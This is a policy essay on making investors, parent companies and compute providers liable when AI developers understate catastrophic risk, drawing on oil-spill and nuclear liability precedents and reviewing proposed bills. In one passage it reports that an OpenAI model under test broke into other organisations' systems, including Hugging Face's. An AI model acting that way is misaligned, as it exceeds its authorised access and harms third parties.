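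In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) argues that even the largest businesses increasingly run dangerous operations through thinly funded subsidiaries, and expects AI to add to the damage. The essay gives no count of these subsidiaries.

The costs Schwarcz describes fall mainly on an established company that has to strip itself of assets. A company that starts with almost nothing has no gain to tax and no payout for a court to reverse, so a rich group could put a risky new project into a thinly funded subsidiary from the start. That looks cheap, whereas moving an existing business such as Google DeepMind out of reach of victims' claims would be expensive and conspicuous.

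The best-known estimate of how often companies shift risk in this way comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who studied small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They argued that large companies had handed hazardous work to small firms to avoid paying for the harm it caused, and concluded that this had raised the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. Their theory concerns diseases that appear long after exposure, which gives a firm years to pay out its money to its owners and close. An AI-assisted cyberattack would do its damage much sooner, so a firm would have to be short of money from the outset to avoid paying.

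Later evidence was less clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared US states' pollution laws and found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but had not necessarily become more common. Strict liability still made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted such laws.

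### What oil companies did after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability and let states set their own rules. Most coastal states put no limit on what a company could owe. The industry predicted that responsible carriers would leave American waters and that old ships with penniless owners would replace them.

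Some companies did look for ways to avoid liability. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) recounts that one oil company passed ownership of cargoes at sea to a Swiss firm controlled by a fugitive trader. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it reached them, for at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of ocean-going tankers in US trade held by companies that owned a single ship rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. But most of that period came before the Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole increase.

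The largest oil companies did the opposite. Brooks (2002) found in *Liability and Organizational Choice* that about 20 of them carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped between US ports in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. In the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed in this way, the amount they carried rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

Brooks explains this with an example. A job is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which causes 1,000 in damage. Care costs 10 and keeps the chance of an accident at 1%, while carelessness costs 2 and raises it to 2%. A large company that does the job itself takes care and expects to earn 79 (99 − 10 − 10). If it hires a contractor with only 500 in assets, the contractor is careless, but together they expect to earn 86 (98 − 2 − 10), because the contractor can pay for only half the damage and victims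 bear the rest.

If there is a chance, q, that the large company has to pay the half of the damage that the contractor cannot, the pair's expected profit falls to 86 − 10q, and hiring the contractor is more profitable only if q is below 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the company expects 69 from doing the job itself and the pair expect 86 − 30q, so the limit falls to about 57%. Heavier liability therefore makes outsourcing less attractive when the company that outsources is likely enough to have to pay what the contractor cannot.

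Some states held the owner of a tanker's cargo liable for oil spills, as well as the ship's owner. Wood found in *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market* that tankers belonging to major oil companies were more likely than others to call at ports in those states. This is the closest evidence that extended liability can lead companies able to pay for the damage to do dangerous work themselves instead of contracting it out.

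The threatened boycotts mostly did not happen. Shell and Elf Aquitaine had announced cutbacks, but both kept chartering ships to US ports. The United States was the world's largest market, and staying cost little more than before. Daily operating costs other than insurance rose by 4%. Insurance, which had made up only 10% to 14% of operating costs, rose by 18%. Tougher rules on proving that a shipowner could pay did not take effect until 1994.

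Spills also fell. Brooks's figures imply that tankers and barges spilled an average of 3.7 million gallons a year from 1983 to 1988 and about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. The Act also required double hulls, so the drop cannot all be credited to liability.

The majors' share of shipments more than doubled for 1990 as a whole, even though President Bush only signed the Act that August and their share of tanker ownership stayed at about 30%. The majors may have started running other owners' ships in anticipation of the Act, or a change in the records may have exaggerated the jump. Their ownership share rose to 42% by 1996 because other owners' fleets shrank by about half, while their own shrank by about an eighth.

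Many oil companies also moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries. Exxon renamed its shipping business SeaRiver, though it denied trying to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off its tankers. The large oil companies stayed in the market and ran more of the risky work themselves, but made it harder to collect damages from the parent company. If Amazon or Microsoft expected to pay for a developer's disasters however it arranged the deal, it might similarly prefer to buy the developer and control its safety work. That would improve oversight but leave fewer independent developers.

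### Investors beyond a court's reach

In 1991 Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay, in proportion to their shareholdings, for accident damages that their company could not cover. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, objected that the capital markets would defeat the rule.

LoPucki illustrates Grundfest's argument with a German investor who sets up a German company only to hold shares in one risky American firm. After a disaster, the German company owes part of the damages, but its only asset is worthless and German law protects the investor behind it. Investors protected this way could outbid Americans who would have to pay damages. Americans could also put their money into such foreign companies. The shares would change hands, their price would barely move and victims would collect almost nothing.

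Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, identified four escape routes in Grundfest's argument and answered each:

- A company could replace most of its shares with convertible bonds or similar securities. Courts could treat the holders as shareholders if the purpose was to escape liability.
- A bank could create a fund to hold one risky company's shares, and sell investors debt and options in the fund. Courts could look through the fund and charge its investors.
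- Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth suing. A federal law could put all the claims before one court and make those who refused to pay cover the cost of collection.
- Foreign investors might live where no court would enforce the debt. Congress could require, say, 60% of the shareholders in risky industries to be within reach of US courts, unless the company bought a great deal of insurance.

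There is some precedent for stopping investors from avoiding liability. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many US banks could owe a failed bank's creditors up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing their investment, and courts had little difficulty stopping shareholders' attempts to avoid paying. Foreign investors would be harder to hold liable, and LoPucki doubted that anyone could trace the source of all the money invested in American companies. LoPucki's newer proposal would make only a company's controllers liable, and would bar those who ignored a judgment from doing business in the United States. It would not cover a minority investor that did not control the developer.

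Grundfest's argument applies better to publicly traded shares than to the present ownership of AI developers. Independent developers have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time from fairly few investors, and a shell company cannot supply $10 billion without a wealthy backer. State funds from the Gulf and Singapore have bought stakes in American developers. These funds own property in the United States and have the money to pay damages, although suing an arm of a foreign government is legally harder. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's will if it completes the share sale it filed for in 2026, a large backer worried about liability could more easily sell to thousands of holders whom victims would struggle to pursue.

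### Backers who ask fewer questions

An investor can escape a rule that depends on control or knowledge without selling its shares, by giving up its board seat, accepting non-voting shares and no longer asking to see safety tests.

No study has measured how many investors would become passive to avoid liability, but there is some evidence from competition law. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership, but kept its financial interest. Google's stake in Anthropic, about 14% in early 2025, carried no voting rights or board seat. Becoming passive therefore seems to be the easiest way to avoid liability, and some important backers are already partly passive.

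An investor would lose more by becoming completely passive. With $10 billion at stake, it wants to know about sales, costs and lawsuits, and some of that information bears on safety. It could more easily do without the test results behind a risk report. If the rule made every shareholder pay in proportion to its stake, regardless of what it knew or controlled, Che and Spier's typical passive shareholder would pay the 0.3% and carry on as before.

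### Why reactor makers wanted protection

Nuclear power is the clearest case of suppliers refusing to accept liability. In the 1950s, General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they would not risk their companies on civilian reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability and requires the operator's insurance to pay even when a supplier is at fault. Most other countries with nuclear plants go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue, even if a faulty part caused the accident. This also means that suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident.

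*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying nuclear law's approach to AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. Extended liability would instead expose suppliers, which nuclear law protects.

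India broke with the usual practice in 2010. Its operators still had to compensate victims first, up to a cap of 15 billion rupees, but they could then recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. According to Mondaq, they could do so even if the contract did not provide for it.

General Electric declined to sell reactors on those terms. Westinghouse and France's EDF negotiated for years without starting construction. But Russia's state-owned Rosatom finished two reactors it had agreed to build before the law and began work on four more. Indian suppliers also worried about the law, and in 2015 the government helped set up an insurance pool to cover operators and suppliers. India thus kept its domestic suppliers and a state-backed foreign one, while private American firms stayed out.

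Suppliers seem to have worried most that their liability had no clear limit. The operator's liability was capped at less than $200 million at 2025 exchange rates, which is small compared with the price of a reactor. But the 2010 law also left other laws in force, and suppliers feared that victims would use those laws to sue for much more. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, this open-ended liability was a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter India.

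There were other reasons too. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after losses on American plants, and the French project faced local protests and arguments over price. State ownership did not guarantee that a supplier would go ahead, as EDF's history shows.

India's parliament replaced the law in December 2025 (King Stubb & Kasiva, *Recasting India's Nuclear Law*, 2026). An operator can now recover from a supplier only if a written contract allows it or if someone intended to cause nuclear damage. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* had described the old right of recovery as a barrier to private companies, and ThePrint (2025) called it a big stumbling block.

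According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, American companies should now be able to compete in India, but nuclear power is unlikely to boom there because renewable energy with storage is usually cheaper. Rathore (2026) objects in *Shared Liability* that the change removes an important reason for suppliers to make their equipment safe. India has no record of serious reactor accidents under either rule that could settle the point.

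Reactor makers could turn India down because they had customers elsewhere. Compute providers might likewise turn down a small country that made them liable for AI disasters. A rule covering the whole United States would be more like the Oil Pollution Act, because providers that left would give up the largest market.

### Who else could supply the computing power?

Frontier developers rely on a few large cloud firms, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that Google and Amazon don't design themselves. These suppliers would find it hard to leave. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted commercial revenue that it had yet to earn, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Anthropic's spending commitments show that developers depend on their suppliers too. A provider that left would lose enormous sales and might have to pay damages, unless its contract let it leave after a change in the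 law.

These contracts make a sudden exit unlikely, but a developer could sign its next one with a financially weaker company. CoreWeave, for example, rents out AI chips and has borrowed billions of dollars through subsidiaries that own the chips. Its lenders would generally have first claim on them. If liability raised Microsoft's prices more than those of heavily indebted rivals, developers would have a reason to switch. The computing power would stay in the market, but victims would have a poorer company to sue, much as they would with a company that owned a single tanker.

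Technology companies are already putting data centres into separate companies for financial reasons. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the other 20% and rents the building. Meta protected the investors by guaranteeing part of the building's future value. As LoPucki would expect, the guarantee covers investors, who could bargain for it, but not people whom Meta's models might injure.

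Lawyers and lenders already know how to set up these companies, so using them to avoid liability would cost little extra. The benefit depends on what the rule covers. Victims could still sue Meta, which is rich and builds its own models, but the legal owner of a data centre might own nothing except a mortgaged building. If a rule covered cloud firms but not landlords, providers would have a reason to split their businesses in the same way.

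A developer could avoid relying on a cloud firm by building its own data centres, as xAI did in Memphis. In 2025 the industry put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at about $50 billion, including chips. Anthropic would need about nine months' revenue at its third-quarter rate to pay for that, and most smaller developers could not afford it. Building its own data centres would also remove the outside company whose records can reveal an undisclosed training run. But victims could claim the $50 billion of property, unless the developer had borrowed against it. A rule that covered chip sellers would still apply to the developer's chip supplier.

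Moving training abroad is physically easy because the machines do not have to be near a model's users. OpenAI and its partners have announced large sites in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, where they can find land, electricity and local investment. But a company that stays American gains little legally. California's SB 53 applies to the developer that trains a model, wherever the servers are. The EU's AI Act likewise covers models that foreign companies sell in Europe. The US government can also refuse to license exports of advanced chips to some countries, including the Emirates.

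To escape US liability altogether, a developer would have to move its headquarters, replace its American backers and probably give up American customers, which looks like the most expensive option. Moving only the servers would cost much less but would still weaken oversight, because American officials cannot inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the Emirates' permission.

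## How could a rule be written so that backers check reports and do not withdraw?

A backer will check a risk report if checking costs it less than either not checking or withdrawing. A legislature can influence those costs through five choices: which backers the rule covers, what makes them liable, what they must have known, how much they owe and how they can earn protection. These choices interact. For example, liability without proof of knowledge may ruin a backer unless the amount it owes has a low cap.

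### Which backers to cover

A rule could cover anyone who owns more than a fixed share of the developer, say 10%. Investors would know in advance whether it covered them, and a court could check the share register. But an investor could stop at 9.9%, split its stake among related funds, or hold notes that convert into shares later, as Google did with Character Technologies. The rule would have to add related stakes together and treat such notes as shares, and it would still not cover a cloud firm that owns no shares in the developer.

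A rule that holds liable anyone who controls the developer would reach the people best able to change a report. But control is also the easiest test to escape, because an investor can give up its influence and keep its money in the company. A test based on board seats would be simpler to verify, but it would also tempt investors to give up their seats, and boards would lose the outsiders most likely to question a risk estimate.

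The rule would most naturally select compute providers by the share of the developer's computing power that each supplied over the past year. Usage records would settle most disputes, since customers can hardly alter them. If the threshold were 20%, a developer could buy equal amounts from six firms and the rule would cover none of them. Few developers could split their purchases this way soon, because providers plan whole data centres around one customer.

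If the rule is based on ownership and computing supplied, rather than control and board seats, a backer can't get below the threshold by asking fewer questions. It has to sell shares or turn away business. The rule would need to count what each backer held when the developer published the report, or large investors could avoid liability by selling as soon as they heard bad news. It would also make sense to cover only the backers of large developers, such as those above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, because a small developer's backers might find it cheaper to drop the company than to check it.

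Backers also need access to the developer's test results. A shareholder with a 10% stake usually has no right to see them, so a law meant to make it check them would have to give that right to the shareholder or to an evaluator acting for it.

### The false report or the harm it hid

If backers pay because a report was false, the state can act as soon as somebody finds the falsehood, before any disaster and while the developer still has money. The sums can be small enough for backers to bear. But it is hard to prove that an estimate is false, developers may respond by saying less, and the victims of a later disaster get nothing.

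If backers pay for harm, victims get money and backers have a reason to care about the danger, but no reason to publish it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects the threat of damages to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks they poorly understand. Ramakrishnan concludes that a government body or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

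A rule could also make backers pay for a disaster only if the developer had understated the risk that caused it. An accurate report would then free backers from liability, so they would have a strong reason to make sure it was right. They would also have a reason to favour overstating risks, and a report that warned of every conceivable catastrophe would be as uninformative as one that warned of none. The rule would also give backers no extra stake in safety once the report was accurate. If the developer admitted to a 1% risk and released the model anyway, its backers could lose no more than they had invested.

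### What the backer knew

A rule that applies only to backers who knew a report was false is easy to defend, and few investors would sell because of it, but it rewards backers who never ask whether reports are true. Making backers liable even if they didn't know removes that reward, but, as in the earlier audit example, a flat penalty can make auditing more expensive than not auditing.

Liability for failing to inquire falls between these. A backer would owe money if it had not made the checks a reasonable backer would have made. But after a catastrophe, a jury might think any amount of checking was too little. Congress dealt with a similar uncertainty for lenders by listing what they could do without becoming liable, and a statute on risk reports could list the checks that backers must make.

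SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of computing clusters to carry out "know your customer" checks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The checks would have covered who the customer was rather than whether its reports were true, but they show how a legislature can turn a vague duty to inquire into a set of steps.

Backers would tend to do only what was on the list. A regulator could revise the list as testing methods changed. The rule could also keep actual knowledge as a separate ground for liability, so that a backer that had completed every step would still be liable if it then came across the 1% figure and said nothing.

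### How much each backer owes

In the running example, the disaster causes $100 billion in harm and the developer can pay $20 billion. An investor with 15% of the shares would owe $12 billion of the remaining $80 billion under pro rata liability, and up to all of it under joint and several liability.

Pro rata liability treats large and small shareholders alike, but if some shareholders are insolvent or out of reach, victims lose the amount those shareholders owed. Compute providers have no ownership share, so the law would need another way to set how much they owe.

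Joint and several liability lets victims collect from the richest backer and leaves the backers to divide the bill among themselves. It puts the most pressure on large companies, which are best able to monitor. It is also the most likely to make them withdraw, because a cloud firm could owe $80 billion over a customer that pays it $5 billion a year.

A cap on liability would make a backer's worst case predictable. The cap could equal the value of an investor's stake, much as it once did for shareholders in many US banks. With a $10 billion stake and a 1% annual chance of disaster, the investor's expected cost would be at most $100 million a year. It could set money aside or buy insurance. But a backer whose loss is capped may not insist on an expensive precaution such as delaying a release, even when the delay would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

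If the false report triggers the penalty, the legislature can use Arlen and Kraakman's method and divide the harm by the chance of detection. Reporting 0.1% exposed the public to $500 million a year in avoidable expected harm. If the authorities detect one in four such false reports, the penalty is $2 billion, 2,000 times the maximum under SB 53.

### Protection for backers that look

None of this works if checking a developer's reports itself exposes a backer to liability. If a cloud firm demanded a developer's test results today, plaintiffs could argue that it had taken part in the developer's safety decisions and that it knew what the results showed. Its lawyers might well advise it not to ask. Similar legal worries made banks afraid to inspect their borrowers after *Fleet Factors*.

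A safe harbour for inspection has to address both arguments. It could provide that a backer does not become a controller of the developer by reading test results, interviewing staff, hiring an evaluator or writing safety conditions into a contract. It could also provide that a backer is not knowingly helping the developer if it promptly passes on what it finds. The protection would end if the backer did more than inspect, for example by ordering shorter tests or asking for a lower number.

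The 1996 safe harbours for lenders protected banks whether or not they inspected. To get more checking, the law would have to make backers earn the protection, which they could do by commissioning an audit, disclosing what they find, or both. A backer that only had to commission an audit could keep the results private, and a duty to disclose is of little use if nobody has looked for problems.

Telling a regulator damages the share price less than telling the public, so investors would resist it less. The regulator could still demand a safeguard, but the public would stay uninformed for longer. The 60 days that the Massachusetts law gives investors to report a fraud may be too long, because a developer could release a model well within that time.

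Two bills have offered developers protection in exchange for openness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Based on the bill's synopsis, a developer that carelessly reported a 0.1% risk would apparently keep the shield, because the shield depends on publishing. The federal RISE Act of 2025 set stricter conditions. According to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer had to publish known failure modes and update them within 30 days of finding a new flaw, and would lose the shield if it missed the deadline or acted recklessly. A safe harbour for backers would need similar conditions.

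### Two rules applied to the same false report

Suppose the developer in the running example has a market value of about $67 billion. A parent company owns 60% of it and an investment fund owns 15%. The other shareholders each own less than 1%. A cloud firm that owns no shares supplies 80% of the developer's computing power and earns $5 billion a year from doing so.

A strict rule might cover a developer's parent company, holders of at least 5% of its shares and suppliers of at least 20% of its computing power. If the developer understated a risk and that risk caused a catastrophe, these backers would be jointly and severally liable for whatever the developer couldn't pay, no matter what they knew or how well they checked.

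An inquiry rule might cover parent companies, shareholders with at least 10% and the same suppliers. They must jointly pay an independent evaluator, chosen by the regulator, to compare each draft report with the developer's files. The evaluator sends its findings to the backers and the regulator at the same time. The cloud firm must also compare the draft with its own usage records. If the report is false, backers owe part of a $2 billion penalty if they skipped these steps, or if they learned of a falsehood in some other way and did not tell the regulator within 30 days. Owners are responsible for half of the penalty, in proportion to their shares, and suppliers for the other half, in proportion to the computing power they supply. Backers that meet these duties owe nothing, and inspecting the developer does not count as controlling or helping it.

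| Backer | Strict rule: most it could owe after the disaster | Strict rule: expected yearly cost if it paid everything | Inquiry rule: penalty for skipping the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (60% of shares) | $80 billion | $800 million, or 2% of its stake | $600 million |
| Fund (15% of shares) | $80 billion | $800 million, or 8% of its stake | $150 million |
| Cloud firm (80% of computing) | $80 billion | $800 million, or 16% of its sales to the developer | $800 million |
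| Each small shareholder | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the strict rule, the parent would probably demand the files and have the figure corrected. The correction would remove an expected cost of up to $800 million a year, while the safeguard a regulator would then require costs only $50 million. A parent about to sell shares might hesitate, because its stake would lose $18 billion if the correction cut the developer's value by $30 billion.

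The fund could ask to see the draft, but it could also avoid liability by selling down to just under 5%. If it found the falsehood after publication, speaking up would cost it $4.5 billion in share value, so it would have reason to press for a quiet correction in the next report.

The cloud firm is in the hardest position, because its usage records would not show that the report was false. It could demand access to the test results, raise its prices by about 16%, or leave the business to a poorer competitor. It might also buy the developer, as large oil companies took over more of their own shipping. After the disaster, victims would recover the full $100 billion only if the parent and the cloud firm had $80 billion between them.

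Suppose that, under the inquiry rule, the evaluator costs $20 million a year and the backers split the bill in the same proportions as the penalty. If 40% of unchecked reports are false and the authorities detect a quarter of those, the fund would expect to pay $15 million for skipping the checks (0.4 × 0.25 × $150 million), against about $2 million for its share of the evaluator. The figures would be $60 million against about $8 million for the parent, and $80 million against about $10 million for the cloud firm. All three would pay for the evaluator, and none would have much reason to withdraw.

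The evaluator would then find the 1% estimate while the report was still a draft. The developer could publish 1%, or publish 0.1% knowing that the regulator already had the evidence against it. The findings need to go straight to the regulator because a penalty alone would not make the fund disclose them. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding them would have to exceed $13.5 billion, more than the fund's whole stake.

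The inquiry rule would not compensate victims. If the disaster happened after every backer had made the required checks, the $80 billion would go unpaid. A legislature could narrow that gap by also making backers that skipped the checks liable for a pro rata share of the harm, up to a cap. The rule also depends on the developer having run the tests, so an evaluator that finds no estimate in the files needs the power to report which tests are missing.

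A state could order the same audit and charge the developer for it without involving backers. Backers would then add only what an evaluator lacks: the cloud firm's usage records, whatever investors learn in due diligence, and the power to withhold money or chips until the developer corrects the figure.

### Do current proposals reach backers?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for US states in July 2026. The stricter one would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would be liable regardless of fault, and every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable.

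The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers a parent or affiliate only if it exercises "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Alphabet would probably meet that test if Google's executives decided when to release models. The OpenAI Foundation is a less clear case. It appoints directors, which is not daily management, but its safety committee can halt a release. The bill expressly excludes passive investors and lenders, so an investor could safely ask for test results but would gain nothing under the bill by doing so.

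The institute's public summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists infrastructure providers as exempt, but the bill's exemption is narrower. It covers only a provider that does not "direct or materially shape" a model's design, training, evaluation or release. A compute provider that insisted on an extra safety test might therefore lose the express exemption. Victims would still have to show that the provider counted as a frontier developer, so the danger is limited, but a cautious lawyer would still consider asking about evaluations riskier than not asking. Adding a sentence to the bill that protects inspection would fix this.

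The bill also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the bill. The aim is to stop developers from pushing costs onto smaller customers, but read literally, the clause would also void a backer's voluntary promise to pay victims' claims, and perhaps the developer's liability insurance.

Under the bill, neither the trigger for liability nor the amount owed depends on what the developer reported. In the running example, the developer would owe $100 billion whether it had published a risk estimate of 0.1% or 1%, and $80 billion of that would go unpaid unless a managing parent was also liable. The bill does encourage candour in one way, because a frank internal estimate does the developer less damage in court when victims need not prove carelessness.

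The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), goes further in covering cloud firms. It treats a frontier model as a product and makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, to the extent that each was a proximate cause. A company that makes a model available to others by hosting it is a distributor, so Amazon or Microsoft could be liable for a model sold through its cloud. Supplying the chips for training would not be enough. The bill excludes passive investors in the same words as its companion.

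This bill also has stronger rules on evidence. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could infer that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Under such a rule, DuPont's numbered and shredded memos would have counted against it. But when courts divide damages among defendants, they would have to consider each one's access to information about the model's risks. A host that had examined those risks closely could therefore owe more than one that had not.

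The broadest proposal for hosts is a single sentence in Porcaro (2026), *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, which suggests that a hosting provider and a model's user might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, was responding to incidents in which an OpenAI model under test broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. "Hosting provider" could mean a developer that runs its own model or a cloud firm that runs it for someone else. The proposal does not cover investors, parent companies or false reports. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for ultrahazardous activities for cases of physical harm, whereas these incidents involved data.

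The main bipartisan proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors had released only in outline by November 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill with safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It does not mention investors, parent companies or compute providers. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor, said in the announcement that the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. If those reviewers could see a developer's files, they might find the 1% estimate themselves, which would leave less for backers to discover.

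Two other bills in Congress target the companies closest to the model. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A cloud firm or parent company might be liable as an operator if it ran the agent itself.

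None of these proposals, as published or described, makes a backer pay because a developer's risk report was false.

### Making rival developers share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making a developer's competitors liable instead of its backers. If a developer caused a catastrophe that it could not fully pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. The proposal is based on the state funds through which US insurers cover the policies of an insurer that fails.

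Making competitors liable could improve reporting because they understand the evidence. A rival that had to cover 30% of the unpaid $80 billion would face an expected cost of $240 million a year if the annual risk were 1%, so it would have good reason to question a reported risk of 0.1%. It would also gain customers by exposing a false report, whereas an investor would lose billions. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* suggests that the developers might go on to share safety tools or insure one another.

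Developers have little desire to show competitors their files, and competitors have a motive to exaggerate what they find. Competitors may also prefer that everyone stay silent if one company's disclosures would bring stricter rules for all of them. Friedman's scheme would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power and AI revenue, so correcting a false report would not change what a developer owed. Friedman accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

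### Compulsory insurance and government indemnity

A law could instead require every frontier developer to insure itself. An insurer owns no shares in the developer and sells it no chips, so it gains nothing from a flattering report. Having to set a premium gives it a reason to ask for the test results, and no developer could operate without an insurer's approval.

Because the premium rises with the risk, the developer also has a reason to lie about how large the risk is. Cover of $20 billion would cost at least $200 million a year at a 1% risk but could cost as little as $20 million at 0.1%. Insurers can often cancel a policy obtained by deception, which would leave victims with nobody to pay them unless the law forbade cancellation. The main weakness is that insurance would cover too little of the loss. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover about $20 billion for one firm,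 which would leave the other $80 billion uninsured.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover losses that no insurer could. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would be based on a regular survey in which independent experts and the developers estimated the risk, and part of the money would go to safety research.

To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of them say the risk is at least 1%, but the typical prediction was 15%. That answer scores the logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. The other 70% gave the opposite answer, but the typical prediction for it was 85%, so it scores the logarithm of 70/85, or about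 −0.19. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so each expects others to underestimate how common it is. Telling the truth therefore looks like the best strategy, provided most others are honest.

The survey would let a developer show how worried it was without revealing its secrets. Trout recognises that a developer would want to understate the risk to lower its own fee, and suggests either offering a much larger reward for truthful answers or leaving the developer's answer out when setting its own fee. Its answer would still affect its competitors' fees, which it would have no reason to keep low. Trout would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

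But the most important evidence may be in one company's files. If only the developer knows that the risk is 1%, leaving out its answer removes the only informed estimate. The outside experts will have read the published figure of 0.1%, and at that figure a fee equal to one year's expected harm would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. Trout says the scoring method needs more testing. It might work better for dangers common to all large models than for a flaw in one.

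### Punishing smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for uninsurable catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an accident did limited harm but could easily have been far worse, the court would add damages for the worse outcome, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

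In the running example, the public bears $800 million a year of expected harm because the developer could not pay for it. If there is a 40% chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause, punitive damages of $2 billion per accident would raise the developer's expected liability by the same amount (0.4 × $2 billion = $800 million). The developer could afford those damages. A lawsuit over the smaller accident would also let victims demand the developer's internal files, so the 1% estimate could become public years before any catastrophe, without any backer having to look for it.

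But the court would need a figure for the risk, and at the published 0.1% the damages would fall to $200 million. A developer could therefore gain $1.8 billion per accident by keeping the true estimate out of its files, and even more by settling quietly before anyone asked for those files. Trout adds that such damages may violate the constitutional right to due process, that courts would be guessing how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety research. Some catastrophes would also happen without a smaller accident first, leaving courts no earlier case to hear.
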